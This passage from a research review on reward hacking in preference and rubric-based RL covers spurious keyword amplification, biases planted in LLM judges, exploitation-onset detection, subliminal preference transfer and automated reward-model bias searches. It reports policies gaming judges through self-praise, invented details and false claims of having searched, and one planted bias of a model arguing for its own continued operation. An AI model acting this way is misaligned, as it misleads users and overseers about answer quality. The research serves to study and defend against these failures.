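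They tested this with DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels, whose quality depended on price, distance, star rating and a random term. Seven other details, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. In the other task, the safer of two responses was always preferred. It usually contained more copies of an emoji in training but fewer in the test. With 500 ties chosen by gap, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties. The emoji result is still poor, since guessing gives 50%.

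Adding ties to the data can also lower the bonus. If a reward model uses only the feature, and the response with the feature is preferred in 80% of pairs, the model learns a bonus of 1.39. Adding as many ties as ordinary pairs reduces it to 0.62.

### Better answers that contain a keyword

Hahm and colleagues changed the starting model instead of the finished preference pairs. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answer that were extremely far apart in quality. One kind was accurate and safe and used the word "AI" in nearly every sentence. The other told the user to do something harmful, gave no warning, and never used the word. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to write both kinds in equal numbers whenever the prompt contained "can you".

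The larger GPT-4.1 acted as the annotator and ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. In matched pairs, it tended to prefer the response without the keyword "AI". But in the rankings, where 1 is best, responses with the keyword averaged 1.73 and those without it averaged 2.59. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%, or about six pairs.

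The bias rate rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The PPO run used a KL penalty of 0.001, and with a penalty this weak, even a small gap in reward can push a feature to 100%. The win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose along with the bias rate. Under the strict definition, this is not exploitation, because the answers improved. The keyword spread with the better answers, although the word itself did not help users.

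In tests with best-of-n, the same procedure made nine other biases more common. Three were propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism, and three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. The rest were behaviours that serve many goals, such as a model arguing for its own continued operation.

The researchers surveyed people to check that the pattern didn't depend on GPT-4.1. Twenty people on Prolific, a crowdworking site, each read 50 prompts with four responses per prompt, and picked the best and worst response to each. This gave 993 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, after the researchers dropped seven cases in which a person picked the same response as both. The keyword appeared only in the preferred response in 36.05% of pairs, and only in the rejected one in 1.31%. GPT-4.1 ranked the person's best response above their worst 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

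The survey shows that people labelling for quality would produce similarly skewed data. It doesn't show what they think of the word "AI", because they never saw matched pairs. The proportion of counterexamples was also about ten times as high in their labels as in GPT-4.1's. That might weaken the correlation a little in a reward model trained on human choices, but the team did not train one.

### What the controls separate

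The team retrained the starting model with smaller gaps in quality between the two kinds of answer and repeated the whole procedure.

| Quality advantage of answers with "AI" | Keyword only in preferred response | Keyword only in rejected response | Bias rate, best-of-1 to best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% to 60% |
| Slight | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11.0% to 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | No rise |

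A slight advantage tripled the rate, and with no advantage the rate didn't rise. The last row isn't a perfectly neutral control, however, because the keyword lost more often than it won there, probably because of GPT-4.1's bias against the keyword. That bias would have held the rate down even if a small quality advantage remained.

The keyword was amplified even without the trigger phrase. When the researchers left the phrase out and let the starting model use the keyword in about half its answers to any prompt, best-of-16 raised the rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. Their test on three other sets of prompts also suggests the trigger was unnecessary. They attribute the amplification there to "can you" occurring naturally in the prompts, but only 4% of prompts in one set, UltraFeedback, contain the phrase, while in 30% of its pairs only the preferred answer contained the keyword. If the prompts were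 a random sample, most of those pairs came from prompts without the trigger.

The team also tested whether the skewed data could affect a policy that doesn't itself link the keyword to quality. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations. Best-of-n with an outside reward model didn't raise either model's use of "AI", so their better answers weren't more likely to contain the keyword. The team then trained reward models on the skewed pairs and ran PPO. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. These rises are much smaller than in the main experiment, and if the team used the same 500 test prompts as before, Llama's is only about twice its standard error. The team compared each model with its own starting point, not with a version trained on clean pairs, so some of the rise may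 have other causes.

The researchers mixed pairs in which only the preferred response contained the keyword "AI" into HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, at 0%, 3% or 5%. Adding 5% was enough for best-of-n to amplify the keyword about as much as it did with the original skewed data. This is probably because pairs in which both responses contain a feature, or neither does, provide no evidence about whether it is preferred. If few ordinary pairs contain the keyword in only one response, the added 5% can outweigh them.

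### Robust reward models and repeated feedback

Hahm's team also tested three reward models designed to resist reward hacking, all trained on the skewed data. InfoRM is the compression method of Miao and colleagues, WARM averages the weights of several reward models that share a starting point, and RRM adds the off-topic pairs described above.

| Reward model | Scores the "AI" version higher in matched pairs | Highest bias rate under PPO | Win rate reached |
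|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | over 0.90 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A win rate of 0.5 means no better than the starting model, so the two methods that limited the keyword's spread also lost most of the improvement in quality. InfoRM scored the "AI" version higher more often than the standard reward model did (76.9%), yet the keyword spread less under PPO. Its bias rate was therefore probably lower because the policy improved less in every respect, not because the reward model ignored the keyword. WARM did worst, probably because its component models all learned from the same skewed pairs.

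The off-topic pairs that RRM added weakened the correlation in the data. Afterward, the keyword was only in the preferred response in 10.32% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4.11%, so when just one response contained the keyword, that response was still preferred more than twice as often as it was rejected.

The team also tried five rounds of feedback. In each round, they sampled responses from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the new pairs to the old ones and trained a new reward model. They then restarted PPO from the original starting model. The keyword spread about as quickly in rounds two and three as in round one and more slowly in round four. It spread much less in round five, but the win rate also rose more slowly in that round.

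This remedy is weak because later rounds diluted the evidence for the keyword and added almost none against it. By the end of round one, the policy used the keyword almost everywhere, so most new pairs had it in both responses. The share of pairs with the keyword only in the preferred response fell from 41.21% to 16.88%, but the percentages imply that the number of such pairs grew from about 2,100 to 2,600. The number of counterexamples stayed at about six.

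The researchers also tried to detect the problem from the starting model's responses. They sampled 512 responses per prompt and tested whether these split into two clusters that matched high and low reward. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and 2 for an ordinary one. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase among the flagged prompts, but 56% of them didn't contain the trigger. Hahm and colleagues conclude on their project page that a new reward model is probably not enough, and that developers need to separate quality from the unwanted behaviour when they generate data, label it or optimise the policy.

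### Amplification without a rater who likes the feature

A rising bias rate doesn't prove that the rater prefers the feature, or even that the reward model scores responses with it higher. The clearest evidence comes from best-of-n runs with four reward models from other groups, none trained on the skewed data. The table gives the average reward of responses with "AI" minus that of responses without it. The models score on different scales, so only the signs and the comparison within each row matter.

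| Reward model | Gap on matched pairs | Gap on the starting model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the skewed pairs | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | −0.36 | +1.02 |

All four outside models marked the keyword down in matched pairs but gave higher rewards to the starting model's answers that contained it, because those answers were the helpful ones. This is an example of Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition, and no change in how the rater scores the word itself would remove it.

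The model trained on the skewed pairs learned a small preference for the keyword. Its gap on matched pairs is about 7% of its gap on the starting model's responses. This percentage is rough because the two sets of responses come from different models, but it suggests that most of the pressure towards "AI" came from the quality of the answers that contained it. The keyword also spread much less in the clean-model runs, where only the learned preference could favor the keyword, which fits this interpretation.

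When a feature spreads, an experimenter can separate the two causes with the random insertion that Liu's team used. The experimenter removes the feature from all the starting policy's responses, then adds it back to a random tenth of them. If clearly more than a tenth of the responses that best-of-16 selects contain the feature, the reward model gives higher scores for the feature itself. If the share stays near a tenth, the feature spread because of other qualities of the answers that contained it.

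## Planting a bias in a language-model judge

An experimenter plants an error in a language-model judge by changing how the judge scores. The most detailed example is CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), the two-judge set-up in which Wang and colleagues added a fixed bonus to the clean reward whenever a chosen feature appeared.

### How CHERRL builds the reward

Both of CHERRL's judges use Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The clean grade ranges from 0 to 1, and in the main runs an answer with the planted feature gets a bonus of $\alpha = 0.5$ on top of that grade.

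The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either VerInstruct, a set of instructions with detailed requirements, or HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. They planted four biases in the judge for each dataset, one per run. The wording bias favoured words like "empower" on the instruction data and closings like "feel free" on the health data. The tone bias favoured polite or reassuring closings, and the self-praise bias favoured a remark that the answer meets the user's needs. The format bias favoured a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

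The policy was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses with a positive result more likely.

Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, the size of a bonus matters only relative to the differences in clean score within the group. Suppose eight responses have equal clean scores and only one shows the feature. Its standardised reward is about 2.5 whether the bonus is 0.3 or 1.0, because a bigger bonus widens the group's spread by the same factor. If all eight show the feature, the bonus cancels out. The odds formula uses the raw bonus, so it is only a rough guide to a GRPO run.

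### When exploitation begins

Wang's team dates the onset from the reward gap and the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature, using the 12 pairs of thresholds described earlier. If two steps tie for most common among the 12 results, the team takes the earlier one. Steps with fewer than 20 high-scoring answers don't count towards the share.

The bonus is 0.5, so the gap reaches the thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 when 16% to 24% of all answers earn the bonus. About one answer in five therefore already has the feature by the reported onset. The table gives the onset for each run, with the range over the 12 threshold pairs in brackets. The last column compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training.

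| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Health | Wording | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Wording | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Tone | None | |
| Health | Format | None | |

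The researchers think longer training might have changed the result of the last two runs. If the team had stopped every run at step 450, it would have recorded four runs without exploitation instead of two.

The procedure measures how common a feature is, not how much more common it has become, so a run could pass the thresholds almost immediately if the starting model already showed the feature in a quarter of its answers. The strict definition of exploitation also requires that the clean reward has stopped improving, which the procedure doesn't check. However, the team reported that the clean reward levelled off or fell in the wording and self-praise runs while the proxy reward kept rising.

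Five of the paper's authors also rated the feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers from four runs, without knowing which answers came from before, around or after the onset. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the answers, and only one answer received both "absent" and "dominant". This shows that the authors applied the scale consistently, but it doesn't confirm the computed onsets, because the paper doesn't report how the ratings changed around each onset.

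### Why some biases take longer to find

The latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest. Wang's team attributes the difference to how each feature relates to successful answers, those with a clean score above 0.5. The odds ratio measures this relationship over the first 60 steps. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.54. In the team's explanation, a feature that is more common in successful answers spreads as the policy learns the task, so the policy finds the bonus sooner.

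Within each dataset, a lower ratio always went with a later onset. Across all six runs, the rank correlation is −0.83. If ratio and onset were unrelated, six runs would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. But the two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets, and among the other four runs the correlation is only −0.4. No feature was strongly linked to success, since the highest ratio was 1.09.

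The researchers repeated the format run on instructions and the wording run on health data with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and they report that the relationship held at every size. Their figures contradict this, because at both of these sizes the wording bias had the lower ratio but exploitation of it began earlier. With a bonus of 0.3, the ratio was 0.79 for wording and 0.88 for format, and exploitation began at steps 133 and 316 respectively. With a bonus of 1.0, the ratios were 0.87 and 0.95, and exploitation began at steps 70 and 262. If the ratios are calculated from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the prediction fails at all three sizes.

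The ratio is also noisy. For the format run with a bonus of 0.5, it was 0.86 over 60 steps and 1.01 over 30. The data therefore support a narrower claim, that self-praise was clearly more common in unsuccessful answers and that the policy took the longest to exploit it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested a predictor called *exposure*, which researchers can measure before training. Exposure is how often the starting policy produces a string times how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a string that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step.

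Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main GRPO runs, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. In all 12, the policy first exploited the string with the highest exposure. That string was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. Six further runs used pairs of strings in which one was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more often. Before training, the researchers used exposure to predict which string the policy would exploit first and recorded their predictions, which were correct in all six runs.

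Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. By then, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the winning string. This suggests that exploitation begins after a few hundred rewards and that the policy first exploits the string that earns them fastest.

In CHERRL, the second judge probably gives the bonus almost every time the feature appears, so exposure would depend mainly on how often the feature appears at the start of training. Qwen3-4B may have been late to exploit self-praise because it rarely praises its own answers at first. To test this, an experimenter could fine-tune the starting model to show every feature equally often, then check whether the odds ratio still predicts the order in which the model begins to exploit them.

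The evidence for exposure also has limits. It comes from one small policy and from mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Almost all the runs needed strings planted in the policy's fine-tuning data, because the base policy produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Three runs without planted strings showed no exploitation.

### A bonus or a false pass

The judges in that study sometimes passed a worthless answer, whereas CHERRL adds a bonus to whatever grade the answer earned. This difference may help explain why the policy exploited the judges only on hard problems. The runs in each of twelve pairs differed only in whether the policy trained on the hard or the easy pool of problems. In seven pairs, exploitation appeared only with the hard pool, and the reverse never happened. The two pools also differed in the sources of their problems, so difficulty may not be the whole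 cause.

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of responses on the hard problems, so an accepted string stood out from its group and received a standardised reward of 1.7 to 2.0. On the easy problems, they accepted about 64%, so most honest answers earned the same reward as the string, and its standardised reward was only 0.7 to 0.8. CHERRL's bonus also raises the reward of a good answer, so prompt difficulty may matter less there.

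An experimenter can plant a false pass directly. The same study used a judge designed to accept every answer that lacked the box where the policy normally puts its final result. The policy began exploiting this judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers.

Fixing the first loophole delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the string the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another string instead, 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

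### How fast a bias spreads

In five of the six CHERRL runs with exploitation, the feature spread quickly after the onset, but in the format run it did not. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the structure. When asked for it, the untrained policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for every other feature.

The favoured wording spread much faster than the structure. In the health data, the wording went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 to 29 steps, depending on the bonus. The structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% with each of the three bonuses.

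The researchers take this as evidence that the difficulty of producing the structure determines how quickly the policy learns to exploit it, and they may be right. But GRPO rescales rewards, which would also make the size of the bonus matter less. The 66% is also hard to interpret, because the judge that awards the bonus also decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and it may have marked some successes as failures. Only one run tests the explanation, since the policy never began to exploit the structure on the health data. A better test would be to fine-tune the policy until it reliably produces the structure on request, then repeat the run.

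Six runs on a 4-billion-parameter model show that a policy can find a bonus of 0.5 on its own within a few hundred steps, and that the same bias can go unexploited on one dataset and spread quickly on another. They do not establish what determines when a policy starts exploiting a bias, because each combination had only one run in the main experiment and the six runs may not be independent tests. On the health data, for example, the wording and tone biases both favoured a friendly closing.

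The runs also don't show how the results change with the size of the policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives some indirect evidence from a judge whose errors were not planted. The share of newly credited rubric points that were wrong started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### The damage and where it shows

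Wang's team tested the trained policies on three kinds of benchmark. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, HealthBench tests medical answers, and Arena-Hard tests general ability by having a language model compare pairs of answers. The table gives the scores, with the training data in brackets.

| Policy | IFBench (instructions) | Arena-Hard (instructions) | HealthBench (health) | Arena-Hard (health) |
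|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Wording bias | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 | | |
| Tone bias | | | 43.2 | 10.7 |

The self-praise bias did the most damage, although the policy exploited it last. On both specialised benchmarks, the policy trained with this bias scored below the untrained policy and well below the one trained without a bias. On health data, the wording and tone biases removed most of the gain from training but still left the policy slightly better than before. The paper reports one score per condition and no measure of spread, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

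Self-praise may do damage partly because it also misleads the judge that is supposed to be clean. If that judge credits an answer for claiming to meet the rubric, the policy earns more than the planted bonus. A judge can reward such claims without any planted bias. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric grades increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing.

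But on Arena-Hard, the self-praise policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 from training without a bias. On this benchmark alone, the biased training would have seemed harmless. Wang's team suggests that the habits the policy learned happen to match the preferences of the model that judges Arena-Hard. They did not test this explanation, and the Arena-Hard score did drop for the self-praise policy trained on health data. Scores on WritingBench, another general benchmark, fell in both self-praise runs, from 4.4 to 3.9 and from 4.1 to 3.3.

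*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a judge-scored benchmark can miss a failure. A policy trained on rubrics for medical consultations improved on criteria about how much an answer covers, but got worse on physicians' criteria that the training had not used. The same judge scored both sets, so the difference came from what the criteria checked. The choice of judge also mattered, because a judge from the same model family as the training judge measured a smaller loss. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers that a judge from another developer failed, up from about a quarter before training.

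The rubric can also hide the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate.

A judge can be especially lenient towards a policy trained on that judge's grades. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that judges rewarded wrong answers from policies trained on their grades 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. CHERRL's clean judge has this weakness, because its grades are part of the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead tracks the policy on benchmarks from outside the training data, using a second, stronger judge that plays no part in the training. A CHERRL-style experiment could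 do the same at every checkpoint.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Because CHERRL supplies a reference onset for each run, Wang's team could test whether a detector would find it from the information that developers normally have. The detector received the prompts, the rubrics, and the policy's answers and proxy scores at each training step, but not the clean reward, the bonus or the rules that marked the feature.

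The detector is a language-model agent with tools for reading the logs and running its own analyses. In the successful traces the paper describes, it compared early and late answers, guessed which habit had grown, counted how often it appeared at several steps, and narrowed down the point where the rise began. With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, its estimates for the six runs were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the format run, where the rise was gradual. The other five estimates were each within 16 steps of the reference.

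Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by 198 steps when it ran on the same underlying model and by 269 to 420 steps when it ran on three Claude models. A simpler monitor, which read three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm on the three health runs. Showing it the proxy scores didn't help.

Comparing early and late answers is not enough to find when a habit began. In a development run, an agent with another model looked at little besides the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631, the end of training, when the habit was already everywhere. The reference onset was step 116.

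All six logs came from runs in which exploitation occurred, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. The two runs without exploitation could have tested that. The detector also sometimes found the right step but misidentified the cause. One version put the onset of self-praise on the health data at step 459, one step from the reference, but attributed it to a formatting template. Developers who acted on that diagnosis would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

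### A preference that leaves no visible feature

Each CHERRL bias rewards something that a reader can see in the answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) planted a bias that the policy's training outputs don't reveal. They gave a judge a preference for one animal, either through fine-tuning or through a system prompt saying, for instance, that it loves elephants. The policy, a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of made-up words or numbers and was rewarded according to the probability the judge assigned to each list. Format rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

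For every run, the researchers trained a second policy from the same starting point with a judge that preferred a different animal. They then compared the probabilities each policy assigned to the two animals' names in answers to questions about preferences. They needed the pair because the shift common to both policies varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect. Comparing one policy before and after training could easily have missed the effect or found one that wasn't there.

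The researchers tried 48 combinations of policy, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and dropped two that failed a validity check. They ran 8 to 28 pairs of runs for each of the other 46, and 17 showed a shift towards the judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate. The shifts were small, changing the relative probability of the two names by about 2% to 18%. The researchers also sampled the policies' answers in 12 combinations, and the answers changed in only two, which could be chance.

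To test what caused the shift, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed. The shift disappeared in both combinations they tried, although training changed the policies as much as before. The preference therefore reached the policy through small differences in how the judges ranked meaningless lists.

The effect seems to occur only when the judge and the policy are the same underlying model. The researchers detected no shift with judges from another model family or with larger judges from the same family. The effect is therefore unlikely to have contributed to CHERRL's results, because CHERRL's judge is a different and much larger model than its policy. An experimenter who uses one model as both judge and policy should still include a second judge with a different preference, because neither a pattern-matching rule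 nor a detector reading the logs is likely to find this kind of change.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, using 40 pairs of runs for each of 12 combinations. By the end of training, the policies' preferences had shifted measurably towards the judge's preference in four combinations and away from it in two. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that planting such a preference in a judge will move the policy towards it.

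## Judges and reward models with biases already on record

An experimenter can train a policy against a judge or reward model whose errors other researchers have already measured, instead of planting an error. The experimenter measures how much the rater favours a feature on matched pairs, trains a policy on the rater's scores, and checks whether the policy shows the feature more often. The error is at its natural size and could occur in a real training run.

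Using a rater that is already biased gives up most of the control that planting provides. CHERRL adds the bonus itself, so it can leave the bonus out to get a clean judge. Nobody has a copy of a public reward model that lacks one bias but is otherwise the same, so the experimenter has no clean reward to subtract and no exact control arm. The rater also has several biases at once, so a change in the policy is hard to trace to any one of them. And the experimenter can't double a natural bias to see whether exploitation begins sooner.

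### Searching for biases automatically

Matched pairs only test features that someone has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026; the third team in this report led by a Wang) used language models to propose the features as well. They count a feature as a bias if adding it to a response raises the average reward while a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it more than half the time. For each topic, the search works as follows.

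1. Six open models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers and scores, and proposes features that could explain the differences.
3. Another language model rewrites answers to add each feature and change as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
4. The search keeps the features that combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, asks for variations on them and returns to step 3.

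A run tests 320 features. Those that pass are tested again on new prompts, with rewriters from three developers, because a single rewriter might make some other change whenever it adds a feature.

The researchers searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They found 17 candidates in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of the candidates passed a final test on unseen prompts. The strangest candidate was triple spaces between words, found on questions about politics. The search reached it in four steps, starting from a typo in one sampled answer.

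| Feature proposed | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search without variations would have missed the spacing bias. These figures come from batches of at most 32 prompts, and the effect did not appear on every topic.

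On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found a more worrying bias. The reward model favoured answers with an uncited quotation from a named official. The team then wrote a broader feature by hand, specific but false details about the event, which raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap implies that the invented version would win about 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

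People can still disagree about whether a preference is a mistake. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting that a distressed user speak to a mental health professional, which many people would not call an error. An experimenter should choose a feature that people would clearly reject and check that the model favours it on the prompts used for training. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

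Wang and colleagues planted biases to test what their search might miss. They added a bonus for a feature, such as an opening "Sure", to one copy of a reward model and subtracted it from another, then checked whether the proposing step identified the feature. It did so most reliably when only some of the sampled answers had the feature. Each condition had just ten trials, but the result suggests that the proposing step will miss features absent from nearly every sample.

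The team didn't train a policy, and they note that one may never learn these biases. Of the answers they sampled, none used triple spaces, 1.6% contained an uncited official quotation, and 15% claimed to have run a search and reported its findings. A false claim to have searched is therefore a much better candidate for a training experiment than triple spacing, which a policy would probably never produce. The counts come from a mixture of six models, so an experimenter would have to repeat them for the policy they plan to train.

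### Which biases a simple correction removes

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models for biases that earlier work had reported. Three were Skywork-V2 models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a bias led a reward model to choose a wrong answer.

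They also tried to remove each bias without retraining. Let $h$ be the reward model's internal representation of a response, the list of numbers from which it computes the reward. The researchers average $h$ over examples with the feature, subtract the average over examples without it, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction $p$. They then compute the reward from

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

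which removes whatever part of the representation lies along $p$. If the bias depends mostly on one such direction, this should remove most of it.

To test for length bias, the team paired wrong answers to school maths problems, all of ordinary length, with correct answers that were either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases.

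| Reward model | Concise correct answer chosen | Long correct answer chosen | Long correct answer chosen after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa favoured length, but the four newer models penalised it, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Experimenters therefore can't rely on older papers even for the direction of a bias. The correction closed most of the gap in four models but did little for Skywork-Llama, the model Wang's search examined.

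Tests on matched pairs and on ordinary responses can also give opposite results. The Allen Institute model penalised long correct answers on maths, but across the responses in RewardBench 2 its rewards rose with length (rank correlation 0.37), perhaps because the longer responses were better. As in the keyword experiments of Hahm's team, the experimenter needs both measurements to predict how a policy will change.

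The correction worked better on hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the rate at which the models chose it over a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the correction, the drop was below 2 points for every model. The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list of options. The correction greatly reduced this bias in DeBERTa, but less or not at all in the others.

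Agreement with users was hard to correct. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer, Skywork-Qwen 8B preferred the wrong answer in 24% of cases and DeBERTa in up to 63%. On one set of questions, correcting Skywork-Qwen 8B cut harmful agreement from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut helpful agreement, where the user was right and the model had been wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that encoded agreement also carried useful information. The researchers put a preference for the writing style of particular language models in the same group. This preference was weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1 between reward and style, although it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some individual models.

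For a bias like hedging, the corrected reward model can replace the missing clean copy. The experimenter trains one policy on the original reward model and another on the corrected one, then compares them. But the correction can also change the scale of the rewards. On RewardBench 2, correcting for hedging shrank Skywork-Qwen 8B's average reward gap between good and bad responses from 10.68 to 7.64. With a fixed KL penalty, this is like raising $\beta$ by 40%, so the policy trained on the corrected model would also be optimised less strongly. Rescaling the corrected rewards to the original spread would remove this difference. For the bias toward agreeing with users, no corrected model can yet fill this role.

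### A judge that passes wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a policy against a judge whose leniency he had measured. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. He compared every final answer with the known solution, but neither the judge nor the training used this check.

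After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The three training runs gave similar results. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers is correct, and the judge passes a share $f$ of the wrong answers and fails a share $m$ of the correct ones. The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy is then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m.$$

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy $a$ can't exceed $1-a$, so a policy that is usually right leaves little room for one. Here $a$ was about 0.2, which allowed a gap of up to 0.8, and Zhou measured 0.74 after training. The gap was already 0.51 before training, when the judge passed 72% of answers and 21% were correct, so training added about 0.23.

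The low accuracy was also by design, because Zhou made the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the policy could reason first, it got about 84% of problems right, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The large figure therefore applies to tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives a similar result on a task without a single right answer. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next reply in everyday conversations. A judge of the same size, given the real reply, scored each prediction for similar meaning and complete information. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model assigned lower probability to the real replies. In a blind test, two annotators compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones. The untrained model won 36.5% of the comparisons,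 and the models trained on the judge's scores won none.

The trained policies wrote long, over-accommodating replies that repeated details of the conversation. Gandhi and colleagues report that these habits all worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but give no figures. This suggests that the small judge had weaknesses of its own, although a policy trained on a stronger judge's scores might find different ones.

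The team had tested its judges beforehand. On 50 samples, Claude Opus 4.5's scores for the two chosen qualities correlated with people's at more than 0.5, and on 100 samples, the small judge's scores correlated with Opus's at more than 0.5. These results are limited evidence that the small judge agrees with people, because if both correlations were exactly 0.5, the correlation between the small judge and people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The samples also came from before training, when the policy had not yet learned the habits that earned high scores from the small judge.

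Neither study traces the rise in scores to a single feature. Zhou's judge accepted wrong answers for reasons the experiment doesn't separate, and the dialogue judge seemed to reward several habits together.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Gandhi's team tried filtering out some of the habits and adding a reward based on length, but the policy found other ways to raise its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a term they define as a correction for one bias that pushes the policy towards another.

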